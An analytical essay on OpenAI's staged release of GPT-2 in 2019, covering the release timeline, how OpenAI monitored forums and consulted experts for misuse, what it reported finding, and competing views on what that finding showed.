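# OpenAI's monitoring for misuse between GPT-2 releases, and what finding none showed

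## The four GPT-2 releases and what OpenAI hoped to learn between them

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, announced it in February 2019 and released its four sizes one at a time over nine months, starting with the smallest. OpenAI worried that people would use the largest version to deceive or harass others in bulk, so between releases it looked for signs that people were actually misusing the model, rather than only talking about doing so. It reported finding very little, and it released the largest version in November 2019.

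A developer that releases a small model and sees no abuse still needs an argument for releasing a larger one. Abuse can happen where the developer is not looking, and a larger model may attract people who had no use for the smaller one.

### What people downloaded

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to guess the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages, according to its post *Better language models and their implications* (2019). GPT-2 is a neural network, which is made of simple computing units joined by connections that each have a numerical strength. Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, describes how training adjusts those numbers automatically as the guesses succeed or fail. People usually call the numbers "parameters" when counting them and "weights" when storing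 or sharing them. The full GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion.

A user types an opening, and the program calculates which words are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. One of OpenAI's showcase samples began with a made-up news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and in the model's continuation a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz finds them. OpenAI estimated that about half the samples were reasonable on subjects that were common in the training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*. The model could do badly on technical subjects. Users therefore had to generate a few samples and choose a usable one.

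Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on text they choose. *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* (2019) describes how the writer Gwern Branwen fine-tuned the smallest model on a large collection of poems from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books. He did the same with the next size up in May 2019 and got better poems. The largest model later proved too big for his graphics cards, so he borrowed specialised chips. Before the first release, OpenAI had also fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that its staff could generate reviews by star rating and product category. Fine-tuning makes misuse harder to find because the model an abuser runs may write quite differently from the one OpenAI published.

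Users run the downloaded weights on their own hardware, without an OpenAI account or a connection to its servers, so OpenAI has no record of what they typed or what the model generated. A developer in that position can count downloads at most. The licence did not help much either. It was a standard open-source licence with an added line asking people to use GPT-2 responsibly and to label the text they made with it. Shevlane knows of no attempt by OpenAI to enforce the licence.

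OpenAI gave a few research institutions access to the larger, unpublished sizes under contract. According to OpenAI's own report on the releases, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), each partner had to update OpenAI on its research every four weeks and submit a written report at the end. Members of the public didn't have to report anything. Solaiman and colleagues could cite Branwen's poems as an example of a good use because he had put them on his website, but a spammer would have little reason to disclose their use of the model.

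### Dates and pauses

| Model | Label in early texts | Released in 2019 | Pause before the next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 117M | 14 February | 76 to 80 days |
| 355M | 345M | between 1 and 5 May | 107 to 111 days |
| 774M | 762M | 20 August | 77 days |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 5 November | none |

The M stands for millions of parameters and the B for billions. There are two sets of labels because OpenAI miscounted at first, as its developers admit in the notes to OpenAI's *gpt-2* code repository. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) puts the first model at 8% of the size of the full one, the second at roughly a quarter and the third at half. Each model was therefore roughly double the size of the previous one, or more.

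Shevlane gives the August date for OpenAI's follow-up post, and the November date comes from ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). The sources disagree about the May date. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that online discussion of misusing GPT-2 had declined "by our mid-May release". But OpenAI announced the 355M model in an update to its February post, under the heading "May 2019", and mentioned there that its staff would be at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, "next week". ICLR ran from Monday 6 May to Thursday 9 May that year, which puts the update between 1 and 5 May. Packt Hub's *OpenAI* (2019), a news item on the release, is dated 7 May. "Mid-May" therefore looks like a slip in a report written months later. The correction is small, but it shortens the first pause, when OpenAI says the talk of misuse died down, from about thirteen weeks to about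 eleven.

OpenAI seems to have timed at least one of these releases to a schedule. In February it promised to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it released the 774M model six months and six days later, along with that discussion.

The pauses between releases also meant that OpenAI had much longer to observe some models than others. When it released the 1.5B model, the 124M model had been public for almost nine months, the 355M model for about six, and the 774M model, the closest in size to 1.5B, for eleven weeks.

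### The harms OpenAI had in mind

In the February post, OpenAI named four malicious uses it could imagine: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). It added that there might be other uses nobody could yet anticipate.

People were doing all four by hand long before GPT-2. OpenAI wrote that this kind of technology was lowering the cost of faking content and running disinformation campaigns, and it gave the danger of deceptive, biased or abusive language "at scale" as its reason for holding back the larger models. The change it feared was therefore mostly an increase in quantity, which is hard to look for because a spam campaign that has become cheaper to write may look much like any other from the outside.

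### How a partial release became a staged one

Staged release means publishing a family of models from smallest to largest, pausing after each one to assess the effects. Solaiman and colleagues later described the February release as the first stage of such a process. Shevlane points out that at the time it looked like a "partial release", in which OpenAI published the small model and withheld the rest.

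OpenAI also gave different reasons in February for withholding the full model. Doing so would limit how many organisations could initially reproduce the work and give AI researchers more time to discuss the implications. The February post contains no plan to judge the larger models by what people did with the small one. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" only in the May update, and MIT Technology Review reported it as a revision of the company's stance. As far as the public record shows, nobody had announced beforehand that the first eleven weeks would be a test.

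From May, OpenAI stated explicitly that staging was meant to give people time to study the models, discuss their consequences, and "evaluate the impacts of release after each stage". It put the aim more directly in its report, writing that it would "use findings from smaller models to inform the actions taken with larger ones". VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* quotes that sentence, so it was already in the August version, and OpenAI did not make up the rationale in November to fit a decision it had already taken.

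Shevlane calls the arrangement a feedback loop between the laboratory and the outside world. OpenAI releases one size of the model and watches how people use it, mainly by following public forums and talking to security experts, while its partners study the unreleased sizes. It uses what it learns to revise its estimate of the harm the next size would do in public, then releases that size, waits longer or stops. Monitoring is informative only if OpenAI would have noticed any misuse that occurred. The new estimate is also reliable only to the extent that people would use a larger model the way they use a smaller one.

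OpenAI named four partner institutions. Everyone else, including most AI researchers, had to wait for the public release of each model size, so the staged release relied heavily on OpenAI's own monitoring. Shevlane reports that many researchers resented this because they saw working out what a model can and cannot do as their job.

Solaiman and colleagues also hoped that the pauses between releases would give researchers a chance to prepare defences and the public time to become warier of what it reads. A pause can do this even if the monitoring misses every case of misuse.

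### What could have changed the decision

In the May update OpenAI listed some of the things it had weighed before releasing 355M:

- how easily different kinds of user could get coherent text out of each size
- how much of the work a human still had to do
- how likely other groups were to replicate and publish such models, and how soon
- "evidence of use in the wild and expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses"
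- demonstrations that a particular use was feasible, such as OpenAI's own generator of Amazon reviews
- how much demand there was for the models for beneficial purposes
- the views of experts and other interested parties

Only one item on this list concerns what people had done with the model, and half of that item is about uses that nobody could observe. So OpenAI knew by May at the latest that its monitoring could not detect every use, and it meant to rely on expert judgment for the rest. It did not say who the experts were, what they had inferred, or how it weighed the factors against one another, and it said it was unsure about some of them.

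OpenAI does not seem to have based its May decision to release 355M on finding no misuse of 124M. In the update, it mentioned "many positive uses" of 124M but did not say whether it had found any misuse. It justified the release by saying that it considered 355M riskier than 124M but much less risky than 1.5B, and that it believed many others could already train a model about as capable.

In August, in the post that released the 774M model, OpenAI came closest to saying in advance what evidence would stop it from releasing the largest model. It wrote that it would take into account how people used 774M. It planned to release the largest model "in a few months", but thought it plausible that a partner's findings, or "malicious usage of our 774M model", could change this.

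The condition is loose because OpenAI did not say what kind of misuse would count, or how much, so it is unclear whether one phishing campaign would have been enough. The planned response also seems to have been fairly mild. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that examples of misuse would affect the "timing" of release decisions and oblige OpenAI to alert those affected. They reasoned that motivated people could replicate the model whether or not OpenAI published it.

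OpenAI had also reversed its default since February, when it withheld the large model. By August it planned to release the model unless it found a reason not to. Under a plan like that, finding no misuse requires no decision and only finding some can change the outcome, so a great deal depends on whether the people monitoring are able to detect it.

Eleven weeks later, OpenAI released the 1.5B model. In its November post, OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. Other groups had published larger language models since August, but OpenAI kept to its plan to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process", a reason that did not depend on what its monitoring had found.

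Solaiman and colleagues cited "minimal evidence of misuse" as one reason they were confident in publishing both 774M and 1.5B. They also cited the good uses people had found for GPT-2 and what OpenAI had learned from its partners and from discussions about publication norms. They did not say whether these other reasons would have been enough on their own.

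## What OpenAI watched and what it reported

Solaiman and colleagues spend a few paragraphs on the search behind the phrase "minimal evidence of misuse." They name the kinds of places OpenAI looked and the kinds of people it consulted, but give almost no numbers for what it found. OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, its paper on GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2. That account is only about two paragraphs long, but it differs from the first in important ways.

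### Where OpenAI looked

OpenAI followed public websites and anonymous forums whose users had a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. Reading these seems to have made up most of its monitoring. People often coordinate abuse openly in such places, so talk of using GPT-2 might appear there early. By November OpenAI was treating public discussion as an early indicator of what people might be developing in private.

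OpenAI listed different places in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* lists forums and chat groups where people discuss misinformation tactics, malware distribution and computer fraud. Only misinformation is on both lists. OpenAI had named spam and phishing among the possible harms in February 2019, and people who do those for money may not use forums that organise harassment. OpenAI did report talk of spam and phishing in November 2019, so it was probably reading some fraud forums by then. It is unclear whether it was reading them in the spring, soon after the first release.

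On all of these sites, OpenAI was reading what people wrote about GPT-2. VentureBeat reported in August that OpenAI had "monitored GPT-2 use by people", but this overstates what OpenAI could observe. People ran the model on their own machines, so OpenAI could see only what they posted, such as a boast, a plan or a piece of code. Solaiman and colleagues do not describe searching social media or news sites for text that GPT-2 had written.

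OpenAI also talked to security experts and to policymakers in defence and intelligence. A member of its policy team, whom Shevlane calls Robin, explained that AI researchers could help a lot with technical questions such as detecting machine-written text, but they had no clue how someone might use a model to topple governments in East Africa, while disinformation experts did. Such conversations could reveal misuse that no public forum would show. But OpenAI did not publish what these people told it, so a reader can't tell whether they had looked for misuse of GPT-2 and found none, or had never looked.

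Finally, OpenAI used proofs of concept, in which it or a partner tested whether a harmful use worked. An early one was its own generator of Amazon reviews. A more worrying one came from the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of the four partner institutions. Its centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. OpenAI reported in November that the resulting models could produce propaganda for each. Extremists with the skill could therefore do the same, but the experiment didn't test whether any had.

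### Three tiers of possible abuser

OpenAI sorted the people it was worried about into three tiers by skill and resources.

People in the lowest tier have little skill and few resources, and may be motivated by ideology or just curiosity. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, where users taught it to post offensive messages. They thought this was unlikely to work on GPT-2, because OpenAI had finished training the model before anyone downloaded it. They expected people in this tier to feed it malicious prompts instead.

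The middle group is people who can program and are willing to build a malicious product, such as a web spam tool. Some of the parts already existed, because programmers had built open-source bots after the first release that connected GPT-2 to the discussion platforms Reddit and Discord. Such bots can be harmless fun. Solaiman and colleagues noted that malicious groups organise on the same platforms, but judged that turning these tools into a working abuse operation would take time and that the immediate risk was minimal.

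The top tier consists of advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-resourced groups with long-term agendas, often backed by a state. OpenAI thought these groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2. It also found them the hardest to observe, even with expert help. It wrote that it could not devote significant resources to fighting them, and it thought governments and specialised companies were better equipped to do so.

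OpenAI's reading of forums therefore covered the two lower tiers but not the groups it considered most capable. Solaiman and colleagues say their findings do not rule out misuse by such groups. In the 2020 paper, OpenAI tried to fill this gap by consulting professional threat analysts, because advanced groups "do not typically discuss operations in the open". It reported "no discernible difference" since GPT-2's release in the operations that might benefit from a language model.

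According to OpenAI, the analysts also based their view partly on incentives. They thought language models might not be worth a large investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that they were much better than existing ways of producing text, and because methods for controlling what they wrote were at an early stage. That's a sensible argument for expecting little misuse, but someone could have made it without monitoring anything.

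### What OpenAI found

OpenAI's central finding was that it saw no evidence of "direct misuse" of GPT-2 in publicly accessible forums. Solaiman and colleagues do not define "direct". Presumably they mean using the model to deceive or harass people, rather than just discussing it. If so, the finding is narrower than it sounds, because a phishing campaign, for example, happens in people's inboxes and would show up in a forum only if someone mentioned it there.

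OpenAI did find people discussing misuse. In 2020 it called this discussion "significant", which gives a rather different impression from the 2019 report. The discussion had declined by the May release, and OpenAI attributed it to the press coverage that followed the February announcement. The later paper goes a little further, stating that discussion of misuse was "correlated with media coverage". OpenAI published no counts, so nobody else can check the correlation, but it's plausible. If it holds, the decline is weak evidence of safety, since people who discuss a model because it is in the news will stop when coverage fades, whatever a few more serious people among them may be doing.

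Those who discussed misuse also showed little understanding of machine learning, and OpenAI concluded that they were unlikely to manage anything beyond trivial attacks. This argument was weaker in June than in February, because by then people could use the models without understanding machine learning. The timeline in OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists, for May, Adam King's website TalktoTransformer.com, which gave people an interface for playing with the newly released models. Solaiman and colleagues recognized the general danger. They wrote that an easy interface for generating text could have an effect similar to that of LOIC, a program that let people with no particular skill join in flooding a website with traffic.

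OpenAI found a small number of explicit public plans to misuse GPT-2, but did not say how many there were, what the planners wanted to do or what became of them. Solaiman and colleagues also wrote that follow-up monitoring found no sign that the people who had been talking about misuse had the resources, capabilities or plans to carry it out. The planners may have been other people, or OpenAI may not have taken their plans seriously. OpenAI had said it would have to alert those affected by any misuse, but there is no mention of an alert.

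OpenAI found no large-scale misuse and no "clear" sharing of malicious code. It probably included the word "clear" because malicious code can be hard to identify. A program that posts GPT-2's text to Reddit looks much the same whether its author wants to amuse people or mislead them, so someone at OpenAI had to decide which programs counted as malicious. OpenAI did not say how many unclear cases there were.

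In November OpenAI added that it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, which it described as "high-volume/low-yield operations", but had seen nobody write code or documentation for this. From this, Solaiman and colleagues concluded that threats from the lower tiers were "not as immediate" as they had previously thought. This seems the most useful of the reported findings, because OpenAI named a specific activity and the traces a serious attempt would probably leave.

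OpenAI also wrote that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but did not name them or explain how it knew. An experiment might be a defence ministry's study of how to spot fake text, or preparation for producing some, and OpenAI evidently did not count these experiments as misuse. This is the only 2019 finding about the top tier, and it shows that governments were interested in the models.

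One sentence in the 2020 paper is hard to reconcile with all this. After describing the discussion that followed GPT-2's release, OpenAI wrote that it had found "fewer instances of experimentation and no successful deployments since then". So people on forums devoted to misinformation, malware and fraud did some experimenting. Either they did it after November 2019, or OpenAI already knew about it then and did not regard it as evidence of misuse worth mentioning. The paper gives no dates to show which.

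### What OpenAI knew at each release

The evidence was thin when OpenAI released the 355M model at the start of May. A senior member of OpenAI whom Shevlane calls Cameron recalled taking fright in April, when a colleague on the policy team warned that OpenAI still had far too little research to decide well. This is one person's memory of a colleague's remark, and the remark was about research on GPT-2's effects in general, which included more than the forum reading. It does show that some of the people responsible for the decision thought the evidence was inadequate a few weeks before they made it.

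OpenAI posted the first version of its report to a preprint server on 24 August, four days after releasing the 774M model. That version already included the main findings that OpenAI had seen no direct misuse in public forums, that discussion of misuse had declined, and that there were few explicit plans for it. Only the decline is dated, with discussion having died down by the May release. It isn't clear what the monitoring added between May and August.

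Oddly, the blog post that accompanied the August release gave readers reasons to worry but did not say that OpenAI had looked for misuse and found none. It listed three lessons: coordinating with other laboratories was difficult but possible, people could find machine-written text convincing, and detecting such text was hard. OpenAI wrote that the research on convincing text made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

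The second version of the report, dated 13 November, adds a passage on the threats surrounding the 1.5B model, which is the source of the remarks on spam and phishing. Those remarks and the continued absence of anything worse are the main new evidence about abusers from the eleven weeks in which the public had the 774M model.

OpenAI did not separate the record of 774M from that of the smaller models, either in this passage or in the November blog post. The discussion it reports is about "GPT-2". Without a finding specific to 774M, an outsider can't check whether the condition OpenAI had set in August was properly tested.

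### Six ways of putting it

OpenAI and the press summed up the result in several phrases that readers could easily take as equivalent.

| Wording | Source | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| no evidence of "direct misuse" in public forums | Solaiman and colleagues, findings | misuse that nobody revealed in those forums |
| "minimal evidence of misuse" | Solaiman and colleagues, overview | a few cases, or faint signs of many |
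| "minimal evidence of planned misuse" | Solaiman and colleagues, conclusion | misuse that nobody announced beforehand |
| "no strong evidence of misuse" | OpenAI, November 2019 | any amount of weak evidence |
| "no successful deployments" | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* | attempts that failed |
| no "attempts of malicious use" found | MIT Technology Review, August 2019 | attempts that OpenAI missed |

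The phrase about direct misuse is the most careful because it is the only one that includes where OpenAI looked. "Minimal evidence of misuse" is the loosest. Strictly, it means there was a little evidence of misuse, but a hurried reader may take it to mean that there was a little misuse, or that OpenAI had evidence that misuse was minimal. The version in the report's conclusion concerns plans rather than acts. A spammer who never posts a plan may send a lot of spam without leaving any evidence of planned misuse.

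The heading in the November blog post, "no strong evidence", allows for weak evidence. A few lines below, OpenAI made a stronger claim, that it had not seen any "instances of misuse". MIT Technology Review made the strongest claim when it paraphrased the report in August, writing that OpenAI "had not yet found any attempts of malicious use". OpenAI never quite wrote that, and someone who publicly plans to misuse a model has arguably begun an attempt.

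The statements from 2019 can all be true. The simplest reading is that OpenAI found no confirmed case of harmful use but did find a handful of plans and a fair amount of talk, which it allowed for by writing "minimal" and "no strong". If so, anyone who quotes the finding should make clear whether they mean the lack of confirmed misuse or the evidence of interest in it.

### What OpenAI did not publish

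Someone who wanted to repeat the search, or judge how thorough it was, would need several facts that OpenAI left out:

- which forums and chat groups it read, and in which languages
- how many people did the reading, and for how many hours
- what search terms they used, if any
- how many posts they read, and how many of those discussed misuse
- what they would have counted as "misuse", or as "strong" evidence of it

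OpenAI had good reason to withhold the forums' names and its search terms, since the forums' users might have gone elsewhere and people would have learned which words to avoid. But it could have published the number of staff and hours, a rough count of posts and its definition of misuse without helping spammers. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the finding of no misuse came from a team reading daily for nine months or from one employee checking a few sites after each release.

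OpenAI gave more detail about its other research. In the November post, it reported a detection rate of about 95% for the program it had built to recognise text from the 1.5B model, and it released the program so that others could test it. It described its monitoring for misuse only in qualitative terms, although that monitoring bore at least as directly on whether to publish.

This matters more because staged release, in Shevlane's words, "relied more heavily on OpenAI monitoring for real-world misuse". OpenAI had to approve the partners' projects, and its own policy team did much of the remaining work.

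Some outsiders who wanted to help did not get the access they needed. Rowan Zellers, who led a paper on a fake-news generator called Grover, told Shevlane that colleagues at the University of Washington had applied for access to GPT-2. OpenAI offered them a demonstration version of the second or third largest model, without the weights. The researchers decided they could not do their research that way and built Grover instead, partly to study what an adversary might do and how to detect it.

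Many AI researchers concluded that OpenAI should have shared the larger models with them. Access would have helped them study what GPT-2 could do and how to recognise its text. It would have helped less in finding out whether anyone was already misusing the released models, a task better suited to Robin's disinformation experts than to machine-learning researchers. Outsiders didn't need the unpublished weights to look for that misuse. If OpenAI had told a second group, even in confidence, which forums it was reading, that group could have read them too and compared its findings with OpenAI's.

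## Three views of what the finding meant

OpenAI published so little about its search that readers had to judge the result's value largely on general grounds. OpenAI's authors treated the result as one good reason among several for going ahead. Others made arguments implying that it showed very little, or that it hardly mattered what OpenAI found.

Few of these writers were responding to the finding itself. Much of the best-known criticism dates from early 2019, when OpenAI had just begun looking for misuse, and some of the rest appeared in papers about AI research in general. Any account of what they would have thought about nine months without a confirmed case is therefore partly inference. This is especially true of the view that the finding showed little, which nobody seems to have set out in full at the time.

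### One good reason among several

OpenAI's case depends heavily on the conclusion by Solaiman and colleagues, in its report, that staged release mainly affects abusers of low and middling skill. A government that wants a language model can train its own. Shevlane puts the cost of the computing for a model like GPT-2 at $25,000 to $50,000, and quotes a higher estimate of $250,000 from *Pretrained AI Models* (2019), by Lav Varshney, Nitish Shirish Keskar and Richard Socher of the software company Salesforce. An intelligence agency can easily afford either sum, but someone running fake accounts from home probably can't, so free weights make the most difference to people like that.

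These are also the people whose plans OpenAI thought it could observe, because they often organise in public. If that's right, OpenAI was watching roughly the right people for the decision it had to make, and its inability to watch states matters less than it first seems, because states could have had a model anyway.

Bommasani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, took a similar view of foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. They thought the most powerful harms "are not obviously fueled by release". They would weigh the benefits against harms from people who couldn't build a model but might want to use one to generate spam, abuse or fake reviews, or to cheat on tests.

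Their list also shows a gap in OpenAI's argument, because people with few resources don't necessarily talk about what they are doing. A troll on an anonymous forum may well announce his plans, but a student who cheats on an essay or a shop owner who fakes reviews has no reason to mention it on a site where people organise hate campaigns.

When people organise in public, a lack of visible misuse is some evidence that they aren't misusing the model. They presumably rely on one another for tools and instructions, so a campaign that used GPT-2 would tend to leave behind requests for help, shared code or boasts. OpenAI saw talk but no code, so it came to think the threat from these groups was less immediate, which is a fairly modest claim about timing.

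Solaiman and colleagues also cited a range of good uses as a reason. These included Deep TabNine, a program that completes lines of code after training on about two million files, and Grammarly's work on correcting grammar. Others had used GPT-2 for games, chatbots and a prototype that answers medical questions. They wrote that this variety gave them confidence that larger models would bring further benefits, which seems fair. The list is weak evidence of the balance between good and bad uses, though, since people advertise only the good ones.

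Solaiman and colleagues also had a reason to expect limited harm, whatever the forums contained. Large online platforms catch much abuse without reading it closely, using metadata such as how many accounts share an internet address or how quickly someone writes. A spammer with better prose still has to get past those checks. They took "some reassurance" from this but added that metadata was no panacea.

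Outside research gave OpenAI more mixed support. In November OpenAI wrote that people found text from the 1.5B model only slightly more credible than text from the 774M model, and that this made it "more inclined" to release the larger one. That is a reason to think the step up to 1.5B was small, but not that 774M was harmless. The Middlebury Institute's success in producing extremist propaganda suggested danger.

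Finally, Cameron, the senior member of OpenAI whom Shevlane interviewed, admitted that the number of similar models already in existence also contributed to the final decision. The finding therefore didn't have to justify the release alone, and OpenAI didn't claim that it could. Someone who thinks it was too weak to do so isn't necessarily disagreeing with OpenAI.

Later writers have tended to drop the qualifications. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, says that OpenAI "did not ultimately find evidence of model misuse". Shevlane summarises the report as finding that concerns about machine-written disinformation on public platforms "had not yet materialised", though OpenAI was not in a position to know this.

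### Why the finding may have shown little

In July 2019, while OpenAI was still watching how people used the 355M model, Aviv Ovadya of the Thoughtful Technology Project and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge addressed this kind of reasoning in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*. They were writing about machine-made text, images, audio and video in general, and they took no position on when to release a model. Some researchers argue that a capability is unlikely to cause harm because nobody has misused it yet. Ovadya and Whittlestone answered that such a capability could be at any point on the way to misuse, and that the danger depends a great deal on which point.

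In Ovadya and Whittlestone's account, would-be abusers must first notice the capability and believe it will help them. They must then make it usable, which may mean hiring a programmer, fitting the tool into an existing operation and persuading a sceptical boss to pay. If it proves unprofitable, they will drop it. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an "access ratchet", because society can rarely undo an increase in access, and misuse becomes much harder to tackle once a tool is easy to use and profitable.

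On this account, a spam business that read the headlines in February could still have been deciding in November whether GPT-2 was worth a programmer's time. OpenAI would have been right to report no misuse by that business, but readers would have learned little about whether misuse would follow in the next year.

Progress along this path can also be sudden. Ovadya and Whittlestone's example is artificial photographs of faces. Researchers could make fairly good ones for well over a year before websites began producing them instantly for anyone. People who set up fake accounts could then use the pictures straight away. Anyone who had looked for misuse just before those websites opened would probably have found little.

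Something similar happened with GPT-2, at least in ease of use. According to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019), Adam King put the full model on his TalktoTransformer website within an hour of the 1.5B release. Anyone could then try the largest version, but visitors had to type in one opening at a time, so the site was poorly suited to producing spam in bulk.

Ovadya and Whittlestone's argument can also reassure. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression in live video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy product, and they thought this made harmful use "vastly less likely". Finding no misuse is stronger evidence of safety when someone can explain why there was none. OpenAI offered part of an explanation. Nobody seemed to be writing the necessary code, and it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages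 from the model without a lot of human oversight. This puts GPT-2 near the start of the path to harmful use, which is comforting for now and a reason to keep monitoring.

It is hard to say how long would have been long enough. Irene Solaiman, lead author of OpenAI's report, wrote in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that there is no standard length for the pauses in a staged release, and that substantial research on the social side generally takes "multiple weeks, months, and sometimes years". She did not criticise the GPT-2 schedule, and its nine months are well within her range, though the eleven weeks OpenAI gave 774M are at the short end. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention two months as a possible interval for reassessing a release. Eleven weeks is long enough to run a survey, but short for a business to discover a new tool, adapt it and be caught misusing it.

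OpenAI may also have been looking for the wrong things. Varshney, Keskar and Socher pointed out in September 2019 that OpenAI had listed few novel uses for GPT-2, yet users had quickly applied it in many settings, citing Deep TabNine as an example. If OpenAI did not foresee these uses, it may also have failed to foresee some harmful ones, and staff who read forums looking for spam and propaganda might not have recognised them.

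Bommasani and colleagues made a related point in 2021, writing that staged release "may not illuminate all possible model use cases". They proposed that a neutral third party decide who gets early access. They were thinking mainly of auditors, who might hesitate to publish unflattering results if the developer could cut off their access. A wider group of early users would help to discover what a model can do, but would reveal less about what people outside that group are already doing with it.

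Staged release can reveal uses that the developer did not expect. OpenAI later used it for CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. Robin, of OpenAI's policy team, told Shevlane that outside users had used CLIP to steer image generators, which OpenAI had not given much thought. OpenAI could hardly miss this use, because there are popular open-source tools for it, but someone with an equally original idea for fraud would have kept it private.

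In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), an article for the online magazine The Gradient, Stanford student Eric Zelikman worried that GPT-2 could be used for astroturfing (faking grassroots support for a cause) that would be especially hard to detect. He thought it could produce any number of short, varied and "practically undetectable" comments in favour of anything. He noted that fake posts in an earlier campaign against US net-neutrality rules were recognisable because nearly all of them followed the same format, a clue that GPT-2 would remove.

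Zelikman wrote before OpenAI had reported anything, but his argument applies to the result. If astroturfing campaigns leave as little trace as he argues, OpenAI would probably have found nothing whether they existed or not. OpenAI wasn't searching for the text itself, so its quality matters less than who the astroturfers are. Zelikman names large companies, lobbying firms and foreign governments, which presumably don't plan their campaigns on public forums.

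### What nobody could take back

Once people had downloaded a model, OpenAI could not recall it. A doctoral student at Berkeley, whom Shevlane calls Alexis, acknowledged this difficulty while arguing for openness. He thought that publishing a model lets the whole field work out what it can do, but he conceded with a laugh that this also reveals whether people can misuse it, "and at that point, it's too late".

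Robin took the same fact more seriously. In Shevlane's account of their conversations, Robin held that a laboratory that spends millions of dollars on a model and then uploads the weights gives up its only chance to shape how people use it.

One argument is that releasing a model requires better evidence than withholding it. If OpenAI waits unnecessarily, users lose some months of a useful tool, but OpenAI can correct that mistake at any time, whereas it can't undo a release. A search that found no misuse in a few kinds of places may therefore not be good enough evidence for release. Zelikman came closest to this argument in 2019. He thought it was unethical to publish a model with a substantial likelihood of large-scale social damage unless there were clear international agreements on how companies and governments may use such models.

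The custom in AI research was that people who withheld their work had to justify doing so. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who trained his own version of GPT-2 and decided not to publish it, described the rule to Shevlane as "publish everything or we will make fun of you". He wanted researchers to be able to say that they weren't sure how dangerous their work was and would like some time.

A simple inequality helps to show how much the argument can support. Let *p* be the chance that the larger model would cause serious harm, and *H* the size of that harm. Let *r* be the share of it that OpenAI could prevent by keeping the model back, and *d* the chance that one more pause would reveal the danger in time. If the pause costs *C* in lost benefits, it is worth having for the sake of what OpenAI might learn when

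*p* × *d* × *r* × *H* > *C*.

As an invented example, suppose *p* is 5%, *d* is 20%, *r* is one half and *H* is 1,000 units. The left side is then 5 units, so OpenAI should wait if the loss from waiting is smaller than that. The sound part of the burden-of-proof argument is that a large enough *H* can justify a pause even when harm is unlikely.

But if *d* falls to 2%, because the abusers who matter stay hidden, the value of waiting drops to half a unit. So someone who thinks OpenAI's search could detect almost none of the misuse that mattered has little reason to ask for more of the same search. They need to ask for a better one, or find another reason to hold the model back.

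Ovadya and Whittlestone note that delaying a release slows the access ratchet and may give society time to build defences, even if the developer learns nothing in the meantime. Zelikman hoped lawmakers would use that time, although he expected someone to put an equivalent model online within a few months.

Withholding a model can also do harm beyond a few months' delay. Ovadya and Whittlestone warn that it may concentrate power in a handful of research groups, and that it may cause confusion or panic by making an advance seem more threatening than it is. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made a similar complaint in February 2019 about the risks of "hinting about dangers" without backing them up. Someone who takes this view can argue that the burden of proof was on OpenAI because it had raised the alarm, and that after nine months it still had no confirmed case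 of misuse.

### Why the finding may hardly have mattered

Many AI researchers never expected GPT-2 to be much use to abusers. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, described their reaction the day after the announcement in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). Academics who worked on language processing were largely negative and said the model was nothing special and didn't belong in the news. Howard was more worried. Zelikman quotes him as saying that such technology could fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that would be "impossible to filter".

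According to Shevlane, some researchers argued on social media that GPT-2's output was too unreliable for malicious use. Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient, made the argument in more detail in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), the article Zelikman was replying to. He went through OpenAI's showcase story about unicorns and found that the animals seem to have one horn in the first sentence and four in the next. The discovery is also new in the human-written opening but two centuries old in the model's continuation. Zhang thought none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly.

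If Zhang was right, OpenAI could have predicted without reading any forums that it would find no misuse. But his evidence was weaker than he first thought. He had linked to the wrong page of raw samples, and after Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed this out, he added a correction saying that the unselected samples were much closer in quality to the selected ones.

Zelikman also replied, reasonably, that fake news never needed to be convincing or consistent, as long as it roughly repeated what the headline claimed. And Solaiman and colleagues describe work by David Adelani and others, who fine-tuned the 124M model to write fake Yelp and Amazon reviews that people found convincing. Someone willing to train even the smallest GPT-2 further could therefore use it for at least one kind of deception. The lack of known cases needs some explanation other than the model's limits, such as a lack of interest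 or a search that missed them.

The claim of unreliability is stronger for bulk use, where nobody checks each message before sending it. OpenAI agreed that such use was still difficult. OpenAI originally feared large-scale deception, so Zhang's argument covers a good part of its concern.

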